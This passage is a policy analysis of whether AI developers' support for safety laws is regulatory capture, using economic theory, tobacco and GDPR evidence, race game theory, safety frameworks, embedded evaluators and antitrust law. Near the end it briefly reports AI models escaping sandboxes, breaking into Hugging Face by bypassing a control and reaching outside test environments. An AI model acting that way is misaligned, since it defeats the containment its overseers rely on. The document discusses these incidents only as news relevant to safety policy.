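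His theory also predicts concessions to small firms, which have more influence over legislators than over the market. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. An exemption for small AI companies is therefore poor evidence that large ones did not want the law.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now associate it with him. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of Stigler's theory, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance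 and still reduce competition. For example, drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and large ones bear the cost more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the market.

Stigler wrote mostly about whole industries, while Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, asked when a single dominant firm gains from making its competitors' work more expensive. The traditional way to drive out a competitor is to sell at a loss, which hurts the large firm at once and may never pay off. Raising a competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor survives, because a firm with higher costs sells less or charges more. A mandatory product standard is especially attractive to a dominant firm that already meets it, because complying may cost it almost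 nothing.

Such a rule pays if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. In Salop and Scheffman's model, if the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by:

ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εs))

Here ΔMC is the increase in competitors' cost of producing one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. ε measures how sharply a higher price reduces customers' purchases, and εs measures how sharply it increases competitors' production. If the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and εs is 2, the price rises by half of the competitors' extra cost. The firm then gains from any rule that raises its own average cost by less than the price increase.

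The formula fits some AI rules better than others. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the early theory dealt with variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. An audit or a safety framework is mostly a fixed cost, roughly the same for a thousand customers as for a million. A fixed cost gives a competitor little reason to raise its prices, so it helps the dominant firm only if a competitor closes, never enters, or has less money left to improve its products.

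One company's self-interest is usually not enough to get a law passed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recalls reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and finding that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in removing the costly ones. He named the pattern after laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because the bars are their competition, so politicians can please both groups at once. Yandle expects such rules to be hard to repeal. He also expects them to be simple and uniform, because that gives regulators less to enforce and fewer chances to make a mistake.

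The Baptists can be right under his theory. Alcohol did real harm, and AI may do far more. But the two roles are hard to separate at a company like Anthropic, where an employee can fear a catastrophe and also own shares that would rise if a competitor failed.

### An illustrative example

The figures here are invented. A law makes every developer spend $20 million a year on audits, tests and reports, whatever its size.

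| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if the law exempts developers below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $200 million | 10% | Nothing |

All three developers also compete in one market worth $10 billion a year, where half of each extra dollar of sales is profit. Each percentage point of market share brings in $100 million in sales and $50 million in profit a year. The largest developer would recover its $20 million if the law raised its market share by 0.4 percentage points.

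If the smallest developer makes all its sales in this market and the 10% burden forces it to close, two points of market share become available. If the largest developer won half of those customers, it would gain $50 million a year, or $30 million after paying for its own compliance.

With the exemption, the smallest developer pays nothing and stays in the market. The largest developer loses $20 million and gains nothing in return unless the law weakens the $500 million developer. That company could lose up to five percentage points of market share, so the largest developer still has some motive to support the law, but a 4% burden is much less likely to close a business than a 10% one.

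The exemption also ends abruptly, so a developer that grows from $499 million to $500 million takes on $20 million in costs. At these margins, it needs $40 million of extra sales to make up for them. It might hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger company. Legislators could avoid this by increasing duties gradually as a developer grows, or by having the government pay for the tests.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

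Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro cigarettes, is the standard example of a company that asked to be regulated. It had fought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to the Supreme Court to stop the agency from regulating tobacco. In February 2000, while that case was still undecided, the company began seeking FDA regulation. Barker's *Thank You for Regulating* (2009) quotes a competitor's lobbyist who called Philip Morris's positions "nuts".

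Congress passed the law in June 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* traces it to a bill from several years earlier, in which legislators tried to balance the interests of public health groups and Philip Morris. Competitors opposed the final law and complained it would strengthen the market leader, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*. Limits on advertising and new products make it harder to win customers away from a famous brand.

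Shortly before the law passed, Barker examined a nearly identical bill that had failed in the Senate. That bill banned flavoured cigarettes except menthol. The FDA could not raise the minimum age for buying cigarettes above 18, and only Congress could ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine. When an early draft left Philip Morris exposed to damages claims under state law, its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do everything it could to kill the bill. The company also criticised two early bills in public while gathering support for them in private, so that it would not seem to be dictating terms. Yet David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, endorsed the 2007 bill as a significant advance for public health, so a victory for Philip Morris could also have been one for public health.

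There is much less evidence that the law actually reduced competition. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* (Levy, Thirlway and colleagues, 2023), a review of the American market, puts the share of Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, above 50%. But three companies already controlled more than 90% of the market by 2004, five years before the law. The review attributes their position to brand advertising, payments to shops for shelf space, and legal barriers, including the cost of complying with earlier tobacco rules. Altria's large share today is therefore weak evidence that the 2009 law reduced competition.

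The most serious competition later came from vaping companies, which regulators barely restricted before 2020. Levy and colleagues report that cigarette companies' share of vaping sales in conventional shops fell from 78% to 25% in ten months, after the start-up JUUL took off. When regulators threatened in September 2018 to pull e-cigarettes from the shelves, Altria's shares rose nearly 7%, their best day in almost ten years, according to a news report quoted on Econlib. Investors evidently expected the threat to protect cigarette sales, though they may have been wrong.

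*Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry* (Mirza, 2019) provides a stronger test, though of a different rule. Countries banned tobacco advertising at different times between 2001 and 2017, so Mirza could compare changes in market concentration between countries with and without a ban. She measured concentration with an index that sums the squares of companies' market shares and equals 1 for a monopoly. Bans raised the index by 0.06, or 13% of its average. Comprehensive restrictions had a larger effect than limited ones, which had little or none.

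The tobacco evidence is more useful for judging AI politics than for predicting the AI market. A smoker may stay with one brand for life, and a ban on advertising protects the brands people already know. AI developers can win customers quickly by releasing a better model, so the nearest equivalent to an advertising ban would be a rule that delays new models. If Mirza's pattern holds for AI rules, requiring developers to publish a safety framework should hardly affect competition, but requiring a long test could.

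Politically, the terms Philip Morris insisted on are more revealing than its general support for regulation. Unlike those terms, Anthropic's framework includes no shield against lawsuits, which is an important difference.

### What happened after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer test case for AI because it covers a fast-moving digital industry with a few dominant firms. It limits how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a large company's worldwide revenue.

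*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) covers the outside companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018, the researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, sites used 15% fewer suppliers, and concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

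The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of the year, but concentration in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% higher. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, so the recovery may have happened because websites stopped worrying about the law, not because competition had survived it. The long-run figures are also less reliable than the short-run ones, because the use of outside suppliers was already growing and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group.

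How the small suppliers lost business matters more for AI than the percentages. Even suppliers that could afford to comply could lose customers to a well-known competitor that seemed legally safer or had a better product. A hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer whose audit report its lawyers recognise. An exemption would not protect a small developer from this, and could hurt it if customers took "exempt" to mean "unchecked". A cheap voluntary audit might help it more.

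Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) estimated a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019, they concluded that the GDPR made about a third of available apps disappear and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2%. In their model, the loss of choice would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%.

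Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, think the study mostly measured Google's own changes to its app store. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require developers to update their apps, and it was also removing copies and apps that broke its privacy rules. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which the law covered equally, had no comparable drop. Europe supplied less than 18% of the revenue on Google's store, which makes it harder to believe that a European law alone removed a third of its apps.

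These objections are strong and leave the size of the effect very uncertain, but some effect remains. Kollnig and Binns accept that the law may have made some apps unviable. In a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Google's clean-up cannot easily explain those answers. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may understate the damage.

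The app results carry over poorly to frontier AI. One person can write an app in a few weeks, and the GDPR applied to that person as well as to Google. Building a frontier model takes a large organisation and enormous computing power, and the AI laws give most small companies lighter duties or none. However, the number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall, because developers could not tell in advance which would succeed. That finding may still apply to AI, where nobody can reliably pick the future leaders either; Anthropic, for example, did not exist until 2021.

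### Who the AI rules cover and what they might cost

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. When Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to have the power to block models, Axios predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules "to lock in its own dominance".

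Most start-ups are in little danger from the state laws because they build products on other companies' models and train nothing near the computing threshold. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the revenue threshold for the heavier duties. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a small laboratory owned by a large company cannot use the exemption.

Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want more of them, just as butter producers in Stigler's example want more bread. But his answer doesn't address companies that offer competing models, which are the equivalent of margarine. A developer can want thousands of companies to build on its model and still want fewer competitors.

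Most published estimates of what AI laws cost are for laws that don't specifically target frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* reports an official assessment of California's rules on automated decisions, such as those made by software that screens job applicants. The paperwork would take a programmer 240 to 360 hours and cost each business about $22,000 to $33,000 in the first year. The institute's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* estimates that another state bill, AB 1018, would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. Those figures were generated by four language models and varied widely. Even the highest is only $600,000 a year, or 0.12% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

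A frontier audit would need rarer and more expensive specialists, so these numbers are a weak guide to its price. The $100 million budget proposed for CAISI, the federal testing body, gives a rough idea of what a more ambitious system might cost. If Congress divided that cost equally among five frontier developers, each would pay $20 million, as in the illustrative example. That would be a minor expense for Anthropic and Google but hard on the smallest of the five. Dividing the cost in proportion to revenue instead would cost the government nothing extra.

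### Whether testing keeps out a new frontier developer

Companies already at the frontier can afford these sums, but a company trying to join them may struggle to. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. The burden on the start-up depends on where the threshold lies and who pays, and the blueprint doesn't specify either.

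The state laws impose their heavier duties only once a developer has large sales, so a well-funded newcomer could train a frontier model under the lighter ones. The FRONTIER Act would require audits earlier, once a developer passes two thresholds: $1 billion of AI spending over three years and $50 million of revenue. For a developer just past both, a cost of $20 million a year would be almost 40% of revenue but only about 6% of average yearly AI spending. The share of spending is the better guide, because investors are funding the company's growth and its sales do not yet cover its costs. A developer that has raised $1 billion for computing power and researchers will seldom give up because of a further 6% in costs.

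Delays could hurt newcomers more than fees do. An established developer can keep selling its previous model during a compulsory 30-day review, but a newcomer may have nothing to sell while it still has to pay for staff and data centres. If it spends $100 million a month, the wait costs it far more than a $20 million audit would. Because there are so few qualified testers, a newcomer might also have to wait behind larger customers.

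The deadline in OpenAI's plan would protect newcomers from a long queue, but it would clearly reduce safety. Anthropic's June framework avoids the queue by having no waiting period. A stricter system could guarantee every developer a testing slot, but the government would have to hire more evaluators.

Some safeguards also cost more as a model gains users, because the developer has to monitor more conversations and investigate more suspicious accounts. Salop and Scheffman's formula applies directly here. If Anthropic already pays for heavy monitoring and a law then requires it of everyone, the law raises its competitors' costs and hardly changes its own. This is the strongest reason to suspect a developer that wants its own practices made into law. But an honest developer that adopted those practices because it thought them necessary would want the same law.

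Support for a provision is better evidence of sincerity when the provision would hurt the backer more than its competitors. Amodei's proposed speed limit, with its wait of 60 to 90 days, probably qualifies, because it would most slow the developer with the strongest internal models and give others time to catch up. His call for industry-wide pacing is more ambiguous, because preventing anyone from advancing quickly would also protect the leaders from being overtaken. Salop and Scheffman also show that where newcomers cannot easily enter, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can still increase the industry's profits at its customers' expense. A shared slowdown could have a similar effect if it let all the leading developers spend less on competing while keeping their prices up.

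Computing power and scarce researchers are bigger barriers to entry today than regulation, because they cost far more than the reports and audits that current law requires. A long compulsory test would be a much more serious obstacle than those requirements if there were too few testers and newcomers got no help.

### Capture by burden and capture by weak rules

People use the word "capture" for two complaints that need opposite remedies. One is that a rule is so burdensome that only large companies survive it, in which case legislators should lighten it, pay for compliance or exempt small firms. The other is that a rule is so weak that companies appear to be supervised but mostly are not, which calls for a stricter rule and a more independent regulator.

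California's legislation became weaker. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53 requires no audits and caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with a computing cost of $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million under SB 53, compared with $100 million under SB 1047. A flat cap also favours larger developers, because $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.005% for one earning $20 billion. This does not prove regulatory capture, because legislators may have accepted a weaker bill after the veto as the best they could get.

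Khan finds several openings for this kind of capture in OpenAI's blueprint. A developer would write its own framework, write the report on it and decide what to redact. The yearly audit would not check whether the report was complete or the redactions were justified. CAISI would develop its test methods with the companies it was testing, and a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best. The blueprint also leaves out the normal American procedure for changing a binding rule, which offers some protection because the agency must publish a draft, take public comments and give its reasons. Khan considers the blueprint's focus on catastrophes defensible but convenient for OpenAI, because rules on other harms, such as privacy violations, are the ones that create ongoing compliance costs for a company with products to sell.

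Amodei says that critics misapply the idea of regulatory capture. He is largely right so far about the charge that the rules burden smaller competitors. The laws Anthropic has supported put their heavier duties on very large developers, and its own framework would let the government block Anthropic's models along with everyone else's. A company that only wanted to exclude small competitors would have little reason to ask for either.

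His reply is weaker against the charge of soft rules. Barker recalls that American railway companies accepted the principle of federal regulation for years before Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, and disagreed only about the details. The details then helped the companies, while the public believed it had won. Anthropic's case likewise depends on the text it proposes to legislators, and it asked for less in its October draft than in its June essay. Legislators should worry most about a law that requires a lot of paperwork but sets no minimum safety standard, because it could burden a newcomer without stopping an established developer from releasing a dangerous model. Government-funded tests, backed by a usable power to block releases, would be cheaper for the newcomer and harder for the established developer to evade.

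## Whether rivals follow a more cautious developer

Until Congress passes a law that binds every developer, a cautious company can influence the others mainly by example. Simple game theory suggests that rivals usually won't follow, but it also shows when they might.

### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to build their next model carefully or fast. The table shows how well each developer does, with A's result first.

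| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for care and 4 for speed. If B is fast, A gets 1 for care and 2 for speed. Speed is better by 1 either way, so both companies choose it and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. B's good example doesn't lead A to follow, because A gains just as much from speed when B is careful.

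A fine of more than 1 on speed makes both companies switch from speed to care, so neither pays it. With a fine of 1.5, A earns 2.5 from speed if B is careful and 0.5 if B is fast, while it still earns 3 and 1 from care. A reward of more than 1 for care has the same effect, whether it comes from customers, staff or a better reputation. With a reward of 1.5, A earns 4.5 from care if B is careful and 2.5 if B is fast, compared with 4 and 2 from speed. A fine or reward of 0.5 would change neither company's choice.

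This assumes the market rewards a developer's caution regardless of what its competitor does. Amodei's "race to the top" instead depends on people comparing companies, since a job candidate who chooses Anthropic for some practice does so because other companies lack it. Such comparison can have two quite different effects.

Suppose the market gives an extra 1.5 only to a developer that is more careful than its competitor. The careful developer now gets 2.5, so it has no reason to switch to speed. But the fast developer still gets 4 and would get only 3 by becoming careful too, so it stays fast.

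Suppose instead that staff and customers punish the less careful company by 1.5. A fast developer with a careful rival gets 2.5 if it stays fast and 3 if it becomes careful too, so it follows. If both are fast, neither looks worse than the other, so neither wants to move first. A developer willing to accept a temporary loss could then become careful first, and its rival would follow. Amodei's recruitment story fits this version, because he says companies became interested in a practice after losing candidates over it.

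Developers also choose repeatedly whether to be careful or race. Suppose each stays careful as long as the other does, and both race forever after a single breach. A careful developer gets a payoff of 3 in every round, while one that breaches gets 4 once and 2 in each later round, so neither gains by breaching if each values the next round at least half as much as the current one. This breaks down if companies cannot see each other's conduct, a problem embedded evaluators could help with. It also breaks down if a company thinks its next model could win the race outright, a belief that recursive self-improvement encourages.

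A competitor the law doesn't cover creates a different problem. If the law fines A 1.5 for speed but cannot fine B, B chooses speed whatever A does. A then gets 1 for care and 0.5 for speed, so it chooses care and ends up worse off than before the law, when it got 2, while B gets 4. The public gains one careful developer, which makes it much safer if every careless developer adds to the danger, but hardly any safer if only the first to reach some capability matters. These payoffs overstate A's loss if B is far behind, because B's speed would then take little business from A. Amodei wants chip controls alongside domestic rules to keep Chinese developers far behind.

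### Leads, enmity and trust

Real developers choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this choice in a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would cause no disaster if that team won. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

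If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

s = Δ ÷ e

If enmity is complete (e = 1) and the lead is 0.2, the leader takes a fifth of the possible precautions, and disaster is 80% likely. If the leader took any more precautions, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's precautions. Additional teams can make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, information about capabilities can too, because a team that knows how close its competitors are also knows how little it can slow down without being overtaken.

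That result bears on a recent disclosure by OpenAI. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company published the history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, to help establish a common yardstick for progress. The OpenAI post it summarizes, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), proposed shared safety thresholds for the industry. Developers need a yardstick to agree on thresholds, but this one could also intensify the race by showing everyone the size of OpenAI's lead. Information about safeguards is less likely to do this, since it mostly lets companies check one another's promises.

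Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They listed five things that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to numbers in the two-developer game: a larger payoff when both companies are careful (the 3), a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone (the 1), a smaller gain from racing alone (the 4) and a worse result when both race (the 2). The other is trust, which makes no difference in the original game because A does better with speed even if it is certain that B will be careful. If the less careful company is penalized, A's choice does depend on trust, because A then wants to match whatever it expects B to do.

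After an accident, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, every developer may decide that racing is worth less than it had thought. They would all become more careful at about the same time, and the first to announce the change would appear to have led the rest, even though they were all responding to the accident.

### How safety frameworks spread and loosened

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks too. By March 2025, according to the evaluator METR, 12 companies had done so, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI.

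Anthropic can take only part of the credit. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Most of those companies would probably have published something anyway. Anthropic's most likely contribution was the format that most later frameworks use, in which dangerous capabilities trigger specified safeguards.

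Other developers also adopted frameworks, but most were less strict than Anthropic's. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. OpenAI's first framework was comparable, ruling out deployment of a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards and further development of one whose risk remained "critical". In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under a framework from the same month, Meta would stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that other tools already posed might not count. xAI's framework was the one Bullock called "barebones".

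In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the other developer's. Anthropic had already said in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised to press the US government for regulation if it did so.

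These clauses are reasonable for one company, because withholding a dangerous capability protects few people if it is already freely available. The worry is that if every framework has such a clause, one careless release can loosen all of them, and the least careful developer sets everybody's standard. OpenAI's conditions would slow that process without stopping it, since staying stricter than the other developer requires little when that developer has almost no safeguards.

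Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. An appendix still commits the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a significant lead, until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. This resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong's model, where precautions grow with the lead. If CA23 is right about how short Anthropic's lead will be, the remaining promise might delay development by only a few weeks.

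The revision weakens the claim that Anthropic leads its rivals to strengthen their safeguards, since competitive pressure evidently led Anthropic to loosen its own. It also supports the company's argument for legislation, because even the developer that invented the framework kept its strictest voluntary promise for less than three years.

### Embedded evaluators

The clearest case of one company following another began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Within a day, Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk posted "Dario is right" but committed xAI to nothing. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports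 that Nadella also supported Amodei's essay, while Huang dissented.

OpenAI announced its programme two months later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four respected organisations, and their tasks are substantial:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert their developers' control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
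- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

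But these evaluators have much less access than employees do. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that such conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak worked with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

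OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of the programme's terms are fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The programme also has rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which are relevant to Karpf's fear that evaluators will end up working for the companies they examine.

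Altman's promise used nearly the same words as Anthropic's and came within a day of it, so Anthropic probably influenced OpenAI. OpenAI adopted a considerably weaker practice than Altman had promised. It did even this much voluntarily, and nothing forced it to keep the full promise.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The accord says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

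1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text says legislators may eventually want to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

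The accord brought Google, Meta and xAI into a common commitment, probably because it committed them to little. Anthropic's example had not brought them together in the preceding two weeks. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories already followed several of the practices, and that the controls in the first layer do not always work. For example, the model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

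A weak common standard can also lower a stronger individual one. OpenAI presents its evaluator programme as meeting its commitments under the accord, which asks for an outside evaluator but not for employee-like access. The programme does meet the accord's terms, but OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's own promise to provide that access.

### The waiting period and the training delay

Anthropic took its most demanding voluntary steps on 30 November. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at improving future models until 14 days after training it, though safety and security work can continue. It also moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to protect the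 new model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he describes the waiting period as an experiment, and it is shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

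| Step | What it asks for | What holds the company to it | Response by 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Lasting, employee-like access and a right to publish | Its own promise | OpenAI runs a narrower pilot |
| White House accord | Four layers of control and auditing | "Morally binding" only | Six companies signed |
| 14-day wait | No use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Its own promise, described as an experiment | No known equivalent |
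| Training delay | No pretraining of the next generation before January | Its own decision | OpenAI had paused frontier training in August |

Anthropic could make its promises harder to break by writing them into the safety framework it publishes under California law, because it could then be fined for breaking them. Amodei says he hopes to formalise the steps over time.

No other developer appears to have adopted a waiting period, though the others have had only five days to do so. OpenAI's proposal of the same date would instead require developers to show, at each capability threshold, that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass. It argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and that common rules would let each company know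 what its competitors had to do, much as in the two-developer game.

Google DeepMind gave a less encouraging sign. Constantin reports that the day before Anthropic announced its wait, DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. DeepMind was advertising self-improvement as an achievement while Anthropic was asking Congress to slow it down.

### What competitors may lawfully agree

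The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but companies can generally follow one another's example if each decides independently. A developer may delay a model on its own, publish its reasons and hope that others copy it. Competitors may jointly ask Congress for a rule that restricts them all. They can usually also share safety research and agree on technical standards, such as common tests, provided the standards don't unfairly exclude anyone.

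A private agreement to delay models or limit training is much riskier legally, because it resembles a pact to restrict output, and good intentions may not protect it. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers that agreed to slow down for safety would have to make a similar argument.

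Even companies that accept stricter standards can attract an investigation. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to cut emissions by more than the Trump administration planned to require, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry. The department closed it within months without taking action, but a company facing an unfriendly administration would still have reason to hesitate. According to Parekh, Washington dismissed September's calls for pacing as a hoax.

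Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold safety talks without the government having to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a law to begin (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to increase capabilities significantly. Its older framework dealt mainly with finished models. Both men can be right, since a company can write safety cases on its own but needs its competitors' agreement to set a shared limit on the pace of development.

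*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a narrower bill, introduced in July by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, to exempt developers that share information about threats. As described, the bill would not cover an agreement about pace. The White House accord does not protect the meetings it calls for either, because an accord cannot amend a statute. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, state governments and private companies still could.

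Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions from competition law in 2004, so companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. The only informal safe harbour the EU has since created for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. A 2021 case shows why regulators are wary of such agreements. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that negotiate a common safety standard might likewise stop trying to exceed it. A law can also require more than the least willing company would accept.

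### Influence or shared pressure

OpenAI had begun to slow down before Amodei published his essay, so Anthropic's part in the autumn's events is easy to exaggerate. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company's appeals for a slower race. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had told staff at a meeting about the idea of a coordinated pause with rivals. Amodei's essay came out the following day, and Anthropic's training delay came more than two months after that, so on dates alone Anthropic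 might have been following OpenAI.

A shared cause is more likely. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached outside their test environments. Employees had resigned, former researchers were issuing public warnings, and many remaining employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Companies facing the same frightening evidence can reach similar conclusions without copying one another. They may also have practical reasons. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September because it was short of computing power, which would mean it had less to lose by slowing down.

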